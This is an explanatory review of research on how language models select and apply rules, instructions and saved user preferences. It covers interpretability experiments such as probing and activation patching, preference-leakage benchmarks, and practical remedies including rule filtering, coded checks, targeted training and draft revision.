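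The errors in IHEval include clearer cases of mixing. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to choose between extracting verbs and translating the text into Spanish, it extracted the verbs and gave them in Spanish. Partly following both instructions accounted for 10% of the errors in two of the four task groups, 2% in a third, and none in the security group. Following only the lower-ranked instruction was far more common, at 61% to 93% of errors. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives an even more literal example, in which the system prompt required English only, the user required French only, and the model wrote a long passage in French before drifting into English.

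Research on *task superposition* may seem to show that mixing is normal for language models, but it concerns something different. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts with worked examples of several tasks in random order. In one, the examples added two numbers and gave the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. The prompt ended with a new sum, 91 + 83, and no indication of which form to use. Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. Xiong and colleagues describe this with a formula that they call a simplification:

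P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum is over the possible tasks, and each task contributes its own complete answer, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that task. If a model gave a formal email a weight of 60% and a playful one 40%, ten attempts would produce about six formal emails and four playful ones, and none would mix the two styles.

Before the model produces its first token, its internal activity seems to be a mixture. Xiong and colleagues found that it lay between the patterns for the separate tasks, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result. But after the first token, the model tends to continue with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". They studied very short answers, where the first token usually determines which task the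 model performs. In a long email, the model has many more chances to switch, as happened in the blog post that began in French and ended in English.

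## Where inside the model does the choice go wrong?

A finished reply shows which rules the model followed, but not why. Researchers who can access a model's internal activity can look for the choice itself by reading that activity, or by changing it and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Reading internal states

A language model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. For every token, each layer computes an internal state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. A mechanism called attention lets a token's state draw on the states of earlier tokens, but not later ones. The model's next word comes from the last token's state after the final layer. Information about a passage can therefore reach the answer only through the tokens that follow the passage, as Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*.

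A *linear probe* tests whether the states contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether they reflect if a saved preference suits the letter that the model has to write. She runs the model on many letters for which she already has the correct labels, and records the state at the same layer and position each time. She then fits a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

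Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the numbers in the state. She chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is positive when the preference suits the letter and negative when it doesn't. If the same formula also works on new letters, a simple sum can extract the information from the states. Researchers keep the formula simple because a more complex probe may infer features that the model never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses this risk.

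Even if a linear probe can read information from a model's activations perfectly, that doesn't show that the model uses it. Laubrock gave open models true and false statements, some containing a negation. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several models that had not yet had assistant training didn't reflect this distinction.

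### Changing a state

*Activation patching* tests whether a state affects the answer. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate it with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its internal states.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the state at one layer and position with the saved state from the Eiffel Tower run.

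If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced state contained enough information to distinguish the landmarks. If it still answers "Rome", the information that matters is elsewhere. Repeating the third step at every layer shows where the information is at each stage of the calculation.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about a location, so patching between them can't reveal how the model represents English or locations. The results also apply only to the kind of prompt tested.

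A probe can predict a model's choice very well without identifying what to change inside the model to reverse it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B contradictory instructions from the system prompt and the user. A probe of the model's internal states predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, though a classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the style of wording reached 80%. Pushing the states in the direction that best separated the two outcomes in a smaller set of conflicts raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%. A different direction, averaged from four probes that each covered one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

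### One rule and four prompts

*Test, then Route* used activation patching to follow one conditional rule through a model: "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt gives the rule, eight solved examples and a new number. Under this rule alone, a number above 5 always goes with the answer "dog", so a state that carries the result of the comparison can't be distinguished from one that carries the answer. The researchers separated the two by adding a swapped version of the rule.

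| Prompt | Rule | Is the number above 5? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | above 5 "dog", otherwise "cat" | yes | dog |
| New number | above 5 "dog", otherwise "cat" | no | cat |
| Swapped rule | above 5 "cat", otherwise "dog" | yes | cat |
| Both changed | above 5 "cat", otherwise "dog" | no | dog |

They ran the original prompt and replaced the state at its last token, one layer at a time, with the state from another prompt. In the "both changed" prompt, the number is not above 5 and the answer is "dog". If the layer carries the condition, a state from this prompt makes the original run apply its own rule to "not above 5" and answer "cat". If the layer carries the answer word, the run still answers "dog". With a state from the "swapped rule" prompt, the answer stays the same if the layer carries the condition and changes if it carries the answer word.

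The next table shows how often the copied state changed Gemma 3 4B's answer when the rule was in English. The model has 34 layers.

| State copied from | Layers 20 to 22 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped rule | 0% | 99% |
| Both changed | 97% to 100% | 0% |

The middle layers therefore encode whether the condition holds, and by layer 23 the state encodes the answer word instead. When the researchers patched the state at the number itself, the effect was largest at layers 14 and 15 and gone by layer 20, so the model seems to check the number there and then pass the result to the end of the prompt.

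The same pattern appeared in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, and in Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met a standard the researchers had set in advance. Qwen3 8B in Tamil missed it at the layer their procedure selected, where the "both changed" state altered 57% of answers instead of the required 60%, but met it at a nearby layer. In English, middle layers also carried the result of other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel or whether a number belongs to a given set.

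### No general switch for the answer

The model must also turn the result of the test into an answer. The researchers looked for a reusable component that does this whichever words the rule uses. They trained a small set of directions in the model's states so that patching only those directions would swap "dog" and "cat". The patch worked on every held-out case in all three models. But when the rule used "fox" and "owl", patching the same directions changed at most 1.3% of answers.

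In Gemma 3 4B, the directions still worked at least 97% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese and the answers remained "dog" and "cat", so they were tied to those two words rather than to the rule's language. Training on two pairs of words together didn't produce directions that worked for "fox" and "owl" either. Another method might still find a general switch, but without the test on new words, the perfect score on "dog" and "cat" would have looked like evidence of one.

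This experiment tested a choice that models get right. They answered at least 92.6% of the original prompts correctly in every language, and the researchers kept only items for which the model answered all four prompts correctly. Each prompt also contained just one rule, so the model never had to find it among distractors. Patching one place at a time might be less informative with several rules. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that this method can miss effects that depend on two parts of a model changing together. Such effects aren't always large, though. In a well-studied mechanism in the old model GPT-2 small, changing one part altered the effect of another by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size.

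### Judging a preference and writing the reply

Models make many wrong choices about which saved preferences to apply. Jang and colleagues tested four open models on the BenchPreS and RPEval benchmarks: Ministral 3 8B and 14B, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In one version of the task, the model only labels each preference Apply or Suppress. In another, it only writes the reply, which gets a leakage score from 1 to 10 for how strongly the unsuitable preferences influence it.

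On BenchPreS, Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences "Suppress", but those preferences still strongly influenced the replies it wrote, giving it a leakage score of 9.44. This score is on a different scale from the labelling figure, so it doesn't mean that 94% of the unsuitable preferences appeared in the replies.

Some of this contrast may come from the prompts. The labelling prompt includes an instruction to suppress any preference that conflicts with the context's norms. The writing prompt includes instructions to write an appropriate reply and consider which stored information is relevant, but it doesn't mention suppressing anything. Such wording can greatly affect results on BenchPreS, as Yoon and colleagues found when they added two sentences about norms.

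Jang and colleagues looked for the fault in each of their three stages: knowing, deciding and generating. For *knowing*, they trained linear probes on the model's state at the last token of each preference to predict whether that preference applies. A probe trained on labelling prompts also worked on writing prompts. In Ministral 3 14B it reached an AUC of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and late layers, and the other models showed the same pattern. No request or preference appeared in both the training and test data, and probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. So the information about which preferences apply is still present when the model has to write.

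The model wrote its labels and then its reply in a single response, to separate errors in deciding from errors in generating. An error counts as a decision failure if the label is wrong and the reply follows it, and as a generation failure if the label is correct but the reply contradicts it.

They tested each model on BenchPreS and on two versions of RPEval, one with stated preferences and one in which the model had to infer them from past conversations. Decision failures outnumbered generation failures in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models' labels were also less accurate than when labelling was their only task. This table shows the share of unsuitable BenchPreS preferences that each model correctly labelled Suppress.

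| Model | Labels only | Labels, then reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 19% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 90% |

When it also had to reply, Ministral 3 8B labelled every suitable preference Apply, along with most of the unsuitable ones. Gemma's errors were less one-sided. The share of suitable preferences it labelled Apply fell from 88% to 64%, whereas a general lean towards Apply would have raised it. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so isolating the effect of the coming reply required a closer comparison.

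### Measuring the lean towards Apply

For that comparison, Jang and colleagues used their decision score, log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress), which is positive when the model favours Apply.

The researchers used three prompts with identical labelling instructions. In the first, the model only has to write the labels. In the second, it must then write "Task completed." In the third, it must then answer the user's request. The model never wrote anything after the labels during the measurement, so only the instruction to do so could affect the scores. The researchers also filled in the correct labels for all earlier preferences, so that one mistake couldn't lead to another.

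They then calculated how far the average score moved when an answer had to follow:

shift = ½[(*μ*_A,answer − *μ*_A,label) + (*μ*_S,answer − *μ*_S,label)]

Here *μ*_A is the average score of the preferences that should be applied and *μ*_S is the average for those that should be suppressed. "Answer" and "label" refer to the prompts with and without the instruction to answer the request. Averaging the two groups separately gives them equal weight, although BenchPreS has almost twice as many preferences to suppress as to apply.

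For Ministral 3 14B on BenchPreS, the shift was 2.44. Suppose a preference for sarcasm scores −1.5 when the model only has to label it for a letter to a bank. If Apply and Suppress are the only possible labels, Apply has a probability of about 18%, so the model correctly rejects the preference. Announcing that a letter must follow adds 2.44:

−1.5 + 2.44 = 0.94

Apply now has a probability of about 72%, so the model applies a preference it had correctly rejected, even though neither the letter nor the preference has changed. A preference that began at −4 would reach only −1.56, and the model would still reject it. A suitable preference that began at −1 would rise to 1.44, and the model would correctly apply it. The shift of 2.44 is an average, and the real shift varies between preferences.

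The shift appeared in all four models. These are the results for BenchPreS:

| Model | Shift when an answer must follow | Shift when "Task completed." must follow | Change in AUC when an answer must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | +3.03 | +0.11 | −0.048 |
| Ministral 3 14B | +2.44 | +0.19 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +1.26 | +0.10 | −0.018 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +5.17 | −0.47 | −0.037 |

On RPEval the shifts were smaller, between 0.30 and 1.45, but always towards Apply. The lean therefore appears when the second step is to answer the user, and a second step alone doesn't cause it.

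Sensitivity changed much less. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the change in AUC stayed within the margin the researchers had set for noise. In the twelfth, Qwen3.5 27B on BenchPreS, it exceeded that margin by 0.001. Still, AUC fell in nine of the 12 and by 0.022 on average, so the models may have lost a little sensitivity as well.

A fixed tendency to output the word "Apply" can't explain the shift, because it would affect both prompts equally and cancel out in the subtraction. The wording of the instruction explains part of the shift. When the researchers gave Ministral 3 14B a shorter instruction that didn't mention using or ignoring preferences, the shift on BenchPreS fell from 2.44 to 1.62. The share of unsuitable preferences that the model labelled Apply still rose from 20.8% to 45.4%. The share for suitable preferences rose by a similar amount, 26.3 points, as we would expect from a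 change in bias.

### Removing the shift

If the shift causes over-application, removing it should make the models more selective. Jang and colleagues estimated the shift for each model and dataset on 20% of the cases. They then subtracted it from the model's scores before it chose its labels, and let it continue to the reply. On BenchPreS, correct rejections rose from 15% to 71% for Ministral 3 8B, from 62% to 85% for Ministral 3 14B, from 80% to 92% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 86% to 95% for Gemma 4 31B. (The starting figures come from a separate measurement, so they differ slightly from those in the earlier table.)

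The correction had a much smaller effect on the replies in the version of RPEval with stated preferences. Leakage fell from 5.37 to 4.94 for Ministral 3 8B, from 5.05 to 4.72 for the 14B model and from 5.37 to 5.03 for Qwen3.5. It stayed at 4.68 for Gemma, whose labels hardly changed. The replies reflected suitable preferences as well as before or slightly better. These results support the causal claim, but they show that most of the leakage on this dataset comes from something else.

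In the second test of the cause, the researchers moved the decision into a separate call. The model first labelled the preferences without writing a reply, and the researchers then put those labels into a new prompt that asked for the reply. This table compares leakage on BenchPreS in all three arrangements.

| Model | Reply only | Labels, then reply | Labels from a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
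| Ministral 3 8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

Making the labels in a separate call helped the Ministral models most. The 8B model got most labels wrong when it wrote them before the reply, and leakage barely fell. Leakage fell to 2.71 when the model used labels it had made separately, so it could evidently follow good labels.

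On RPEval, the separate call changed leakage by about one point or less, and raised it in three of eight cases. This is probably because the models make many labelling errors on RPEval even when they have no answer to write. Removing a bias that comes from having to answer can't correct those errors. With no answer to write, Gemma wrongly labelled 26% of the irrelevant stated preferences Apply. An average request has about four of these preferences, so roughly one per request gets the wrong label.

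The BenchPreS results also limit what the bias can explain. For Gemma and Qwen3.5, most of the improvement came from writing labels before the reply, even with the bias present. When a model writes only a reply, there is no label to check, and the model may never decide on each preference separately. The evidence that the decision is the weak stage is therefore strong for replies that begin with labels but less direct for ordinary replies.

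### More reasoning did not remove the fault

Jang and colleagues tested whether the leakage happens because models answer too quickly, and found that more reasoning didn't reduce it. They ran GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with low, medium and high reasoning budgets, and its leakage scores on BenchPreS were 8.04, 8.16 and 8.06. On RPEval with stated preferences, its scores rose slightly, from 7.11 to 7.25. Gemma's leakage on BenchPreS was 9.57 with its reasoning mode on and 9.44 with it off.

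Telling the model what to reason about worked better. When the prompt told Gemma to decide on each preference before replying, and Gemma did this in its reasoning, leakage fell from 9.57 to 5.08. In the reasoning version of Ministral 3 14B, leakage fell from 8.70 to 4.96. Wrong decisions were still the most common error in both models.

### How far the explanation reaches

The probes leave a gap in the account of the "knowing" stage. They read the model's state at each preference, before the model starts its reply, and Jang and colleagues didn't patch those states to see whether the reply would change. Information about whether a preference is suitable may therefore be present at the preference without reaching the point where the model writes. Their results give some reason to suspect this, because the models often applied preferences that the probe had classified with high confidence as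 unsuitable.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, intervened on internal states that carry a rule. They changed the rule in a prompt, measured how the model's states differed, and added that difference back while the model worked from the changed prompt. Across three models, this restored the original rule's behaviour in 98% of cases on average, compared with 8% for a control without the rule's content. They also found that a rule can be present in the states without determining the output, because its influence on the crucial words is too weak or its separate effects cancel out. A similar experiment on saved preferences could show whether the signal to suppress a preference affects the reply.

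The findings are also limited to open models of up to 31 billion parameters, because Jang and colleagues needed access to internal states and exact label probabilities. Proprietary models such as Gemini 3 Pro also over-apply preferences on BenchPreS, but nobody has shown that the same shift causes this.

The preferences in these benchmarks also have no stated conditions, unlike a rule such as "give the order number when a refund is mentioned". *Test, then Route* found that models clearly represent whether a simple stated condition holds, but it didn't test whether the prospect of writing a long answer makes them apply the rule even when the condition doesn't hold. Jang and colleagues predict, but have not shown, similar shifts wherever a model must judge and write in the same prompt.

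Models don't lean towards action in every task. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models questions such as whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room. They could reliably locate the threshold for answering yes in 21 models that weren't using step-by-step reasoning, and 18 of these answered yes less often than they should have. The researchers could also move a model's threshold without significantly changing its sensitivity, so the two are separable in this task too.

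Models can also fail to apply relevant preferences. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on preferences scattered through long conversation histories. For example, a user might mention a peanut allergy in an email and later ask for a Thai dish. The best system acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall when asked directly. Every preference in the test was relevant to the request, so the results don't show whether these systems also apply irrelevant ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Apply score, as Jang and colleagues did, would probably make models miss relevant preferences more often.

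## What helps a model pick the right rule?

A model can misapply fewer rules simply by applying fewer rules, so we have to judge a remedy both by how often the model applies a rule it shouldn't and by how often it misses one it should apply. We have already mentioned several simple remedies: adding two sentences about what suits the recipient, having the model label its rules in a separate call, repeating the rules at the end of the context, and rewriting a long list. Other remedies filter the rules before the model sees them, use ordinary code to check whether a rule's condition is met, retrain the model, or revise its draft.

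### Loading a rule only when it may apply

A model can't misapply a rule that isn't in its context. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot use file patterns to keep some rules out. According to GitHub (2025), the line `applyTo: "app/models/**/*.rb"` at the top of an instruction file limits it to Ruby files in one folder, and a newer setting, `excludeAgent`, hides a file from a chosen kind of agent, so that a rule for writing code needn't reach the agent that reviews code. Anthropic recommends skills for rules tied to a type of task. A skill's name and description load at the start of a session, and the rest loads only when the user invokes the skill or Claude matches it to the task. The model still has to judge whether a skill's description fits, whereas software checks the file patterns.

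In RuleWeaver, MiniMax-M2.7 cited far more of the needed rules when it was given only those rules than when it was given 200. This gives some idea of the possible gain from filtering, but the test used the answer key to pick the rules, and a file pattern is a much cruder filter. Evidence on rule files in general is mixed. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites one study in which rule files saved time and tokens, and another in which files written by people improved task success only marginally.

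*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports the closest controlled test, using 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule required the agent to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`, which it never did unprompted. Compliance didn't detectably change with file length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position, the number of other instruction files, or even a contradictory instruction in a second file. The coding task mattered much more, with compliance differing by 26 points between two tasks of similar size. The experiment could easily have detected a 15-point effect of file length, but had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point one.

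This result counts against Anthropic's advice that files over 200 lines reduce adherence, at least for one simple rule. It doesn't show whether file patterns help, because the rule applied to every function and was always in the main file. McMillan also didn't measure whether the agent applied any of the other rules where they didn't belong, which is the error a filter should prevent.

A filter can also hide a rule that the model needs. A Claude Code agent that creates a new file without first reading a similar one may never see the rule for that folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code condenses a long session, it drops each subfolder's CLAUDE.md file from its context until Claude next reads a file in that subfolder.

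The filter that decides which rules to load may sometimes fail. On Cursor's forum, the posts *"Apply to specific files" Rules do not appear to be applied?* and *Glob pattern rules are never respected by agent* report that rules with file patterns failed to load while always-on rules worked. In *I am not clear on how exactly cursor rules are applied*, a user reports that rules left to the agent's judgement mostly didn't load either. These few complaints don't show how common the problem is, but when a rule doesn't load, it's easy to think the model disobeyed it. Claude Code users can check by having it log which instruction files it loaded, when and why.

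Relying on the agent to open a file that contains the rule is even riskier. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study of open-source projects' rules on AI contributions, in which agents without a reminder opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

### Letting code test the condition

Code can test a condition that depends on a number, a date, a file path or an entry in a list. It can't tell whether a joke would suit a court clerk. Many conditions fall in between, including some from the earlier examples:

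| Condition | What code can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A payment exceeds £5,000 | The amount | Nothing, if the amount is in a form |
| The recipient is a client | Whether the address is on the client list | Whether an unlisted person counts as a client |
| An email has more than three items | The count | What counts as an item |
| Someone mentions a refund | Whether the word "refund" appears | Whether "I want my money back" counts |

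*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues 13 ways to divide such work between a language model and coded rules. In one, "Model as Sensor", the model reads a document and reports each fact with a word-for-word quotation. Software checks that the quotation occurs in the document, and a coded rule determines whether the fact counts. The quotation check catches invented evidence but not a misreading of real evidence. If the document doesn't settle the matter, the condition stays "unknown" rather than defaulting to "no", so the software can pass the case to a person.

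For long procedures, another option is to have code select the next question in an interview, a model ask it, and a judge model decide only whether the reply answers it. Handschuh and colleagues tested this on made-up intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, and the combined system reached the right decision in all 770 runs. A model applying the same rules from its prompt was right in at least 58 of 60 runs at each length up to 48 questions, but in only 39 of 60 with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. The two systems cost about the same at those two longer lengths.

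With fewer rules, code may add expense and new errors. On a simple review of five documents, a model alone made no mistakes in 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents a run, compared with 0.72 cents for the combined system. In a test with simulated callers to a medical helpline, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the combined system in 243. Handschuh and colleagues traced the combined system's errors to a single fault in its judge. After they fixed it, the system was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. The check on quotations can also reduce accuracy. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at extracting facts was 45%, compared with 60% without it, because the model often found the right value but couldn't quote the text exactly.

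These results come mostly from artificial cases and one family of models, and the researchers built the rule engine themselves. Code also applies a condition exactly as written, so it would reproduce any gap in an airline's refund policy every time.

Code can carry out some rules as well as test them. A *hook* in Claude Code runs a command at a fixed point, for example to format a file after each edit or to block a forbidden action. Anthropic recommends hooks for anything that must always or never happen. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in a project file into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone.

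### Training a model on a rule's limits

When no code can test the condition, training may improve the model's own judgement. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, introduced a method called C3PO that starts from one sentence of feedback. In one example, the user wants code and no explanation in reply to specific Python questions. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes *in-scope* prompts, to which the feedback applies, such as a request for a basic queue in Python.
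2. GPT-4 also writes *near-scope* prompts, which look related but fall outside the feedback, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular. Unrelated *out-of-scope* prompts come from an existing collection.
3. The model answers every prompt without the feedback, then revises its in-scope answers to follow it.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers to in-scope prompts and to keep its original answers to all the others.

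The quantity that training minimises has a term for each set of prompts:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. The first term falls as the model comes to favour revised answers over original ones. The other two terms rise if the model drifts from its original answers, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much that drift matters.

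Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral 7B with 100 pieces of feedback, half written by GPT-4. The adherence score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback than the original model's did. The unwanted change, ideally 0, is the average size of that difference on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts.

| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change elsewhere |
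|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about scope first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompt in the first row already included an instruction to use the feedback only where it applied. Having the model reason about scope before answering halved the unwanted change but also cut adherence by 40%, as we would expect if it mainly made the model less likely to apply the feedback at all. C3PO cut the unwanted change by 70% and adherence by only 17%, so the model became better at distinguishing where the feedback applied. Training without prompts outside the feedback's scope gave the worst results in the table, so including them was essential.

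Each piece of feedback requires a new training run and a new dataset, which includes 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts. Stephan and colleagues also tried combining two pieces of feedback by training on each separately and adding the resulting weight changes together. This worked almost as well as using each piece alone, but they tried only ten pairs and never combined more than two pieces. A user with forty preferences would be far outside what they tested. They also used Mistral 7B, an old, small model. Newer models may be better at applying feedback from a prompt only where it is relevant.

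Later work on verbal feedback has mostly studied how models learn from criticism of a single answer, which doesn't involve deciding which other prompts the criticism should affect. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that train on a prompt, a criticism of one answer and a corrected answer. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains models directly on comments about their responses. *More Than a Score* (2026) reviews only one approach that limits changes in unrelated contexts, and its description matches C3PO.

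### Rewarding only the right branch

Training can also target conditional rules in general, so the model doesn't need retraining for each new rule. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Training for instruction following usually averages the scores for all the rules in a prompt, which works badly when some rules don't apply.

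Suppose the instruction is "If the article is about finance, include a disclaimer; otherwise, include a question", and the article is about finance. LsrIF, the method that Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, developed, scores only the branch whose condition holds:

| The answer includes | Average of both branches | LsrIF |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 0.5 | 1 |
| A question | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

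Averaging gives the same reward for following the right branch as for following the wrong one, and the highest reward for following both. LsrIF favors the right branch over the wrong one, but its formula still gives full reward to an answer that follows both. It therefore doesn't discourage a model from also following the wrong branch when the two are compatible.

To build the training data, GPT-4.1 added rules to existing tasks and arranged them in parallel, in sequence or as branches. This produced 10,574 conditional structures. GPT-4.1 also determined which condition held. Programs checked simple rules such as length limits, and a trained model checked the rest. The trained model's judgments agreed reasonably well with people's.

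On ComplexBench's nested instructions, the gains were larger at the deeper level:

| Model | Two levels, before and after | Three levels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.7 → 44.3 | 40.0 → 45.9 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.1 → 68.7 | 54.7 → 69.1 |

On AGENTIF, whose rules come from real agents, the change across six models ranged from −0.5 to +8.7 points.

We can't tell how much of this improvement comes from scoring the right branch, because the nested instructions also contain ordered steps, which LsrIF trains separately. When Ren and colleagues retrained Distill-Qwen-7B without branch selection, it scored 67.9 on IFEval, compared with 71.5 with the full method and 61.7 before any training. But every rule in IFEval applies, so this is weak evidence about how well models handle conditional rules. The method requires access to the model's weights and nine high-end processors,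 and nobody has reported results for models above 14 billion parameters.

### Revising the draft

A model that chose the right rules may still break some of them in its answer. Elder and colleagues tried to repair such failures by having models revise their drafts. In the simplest version, a judge model lists the broken rules and the original model rewrites the draft to follow them. In the most successful version, the original model writes five revisions and the judge picks the one that seems to follow the most rules.

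With ten rules, the second version raised the share of rules that Llama 3.3 70B followed from 66% to 70%. Replacing the judge with a program that checked the rules exactly raised the share to 75%. The judge was only 73% accurate, so it often passed over the best revision. Revising a draft worked better than writing five new answers from scratch, but it cost slightly more. Revision also made at most 1.3% of answers stray from the user's question.

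In Elder and colleagues' study, adding the judge's explanations to the revision request slightly reduced the gain. Handschuh and colleagues found the opposite when models repaired faulty code. The models succeeded at the first attempt in 5 of 10 repairs when the error message was "expected ';'", and in all 10 when it included the fix. Those messages came from a program that had correctly identified the error, whereas Elder and colleagues' explanations came from an unreliable judge.

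Every rule in this study always applied, so the study shows only how well revision corrects failures to follow applicable rules. The method could do harm with conditional rules, because the judge must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a text follows each rule and can't answer "not applicable". If it marks an irrelevant rule as broken, the model will add something that doesn't belong.

Elder and colleagues also devised a way to estimate, before deployment, how much a set of rules pulls in different directions. They give the model two rules at a time, collect several answers, and record how often it breaks at least one of the two. For a set of *k* rules,

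conflict score = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ / *k*

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the failure figure for rules *i* and *j*, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The average score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten. But each rule has one partner in a set of two and nine in a set of ten, and dividing by the number of partners gives 0.24 and 0.23. The pairs therefore didn't get any harder, and the total rose only because there were more of them.

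The score also counts a failure when one rule is hard to follow by itself, a flaw that Anand and Chattaraj's measure avoids. The score's correlation with the share of rules followed weakened from −0.79 with two rules to −0.37 with ten, so it is least informative for long lists, where a developer would most want a warning.

### Wording a rule

The cheapest remedy is to write the rule more clearly. "Code only when I paste code" leaves the model to guess what the user means. A fuller version states the condition, an exception and a case where the rule doesn't apply:

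> When my message contains code, reply with code and no explanation. If I ask what the code does, explain it in words. Don't apply this rule to emails, even if they are about software.

Experiments support some of the usual advice on wording, while the rest is only practice:

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write out the intended scope and exceptions | Tested. Clarifying an airline's policy greatly improved Gemini 3 Pro's results on tasks built around its gaps. |
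| Remind the model to apply only suitable rules | Tested, with mixed results. It helped with formal letters but not with everyday recommendations. |
| Describe a case where the rule doesn't apply | Practice. C3PO used such cases for training, not in the prompt. |
| Make the rule easy to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" | Practice, recommended by Anthropic. |
| Keep rule files short | Practice. Anthropic suggests under 200 lines and Cursor under 500. McMillan found no effect for one simple rule. |
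| Use headings and bullets | Tested. Eliav found that performance collapsed on long lists whatever the format. |
| Remove contradictions | Practice. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick either rule. McMillan found no effect from one contradiction. |

Worked examples misled models in both RuleArena and the tests by Razmara and colleagues, so examples need some care. A short description of a case outside a rule's scope is probably safer than a full sample answer, but this is also untested.

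A user can check a new rule with a few requests that fall just outside its scope, like C3PO's near-scope prompts. For the rule above, the user could ask which programming language to learn first, both with and without the rule. If the model replies in code with the rule but not without it, the rule's wording still needs work.
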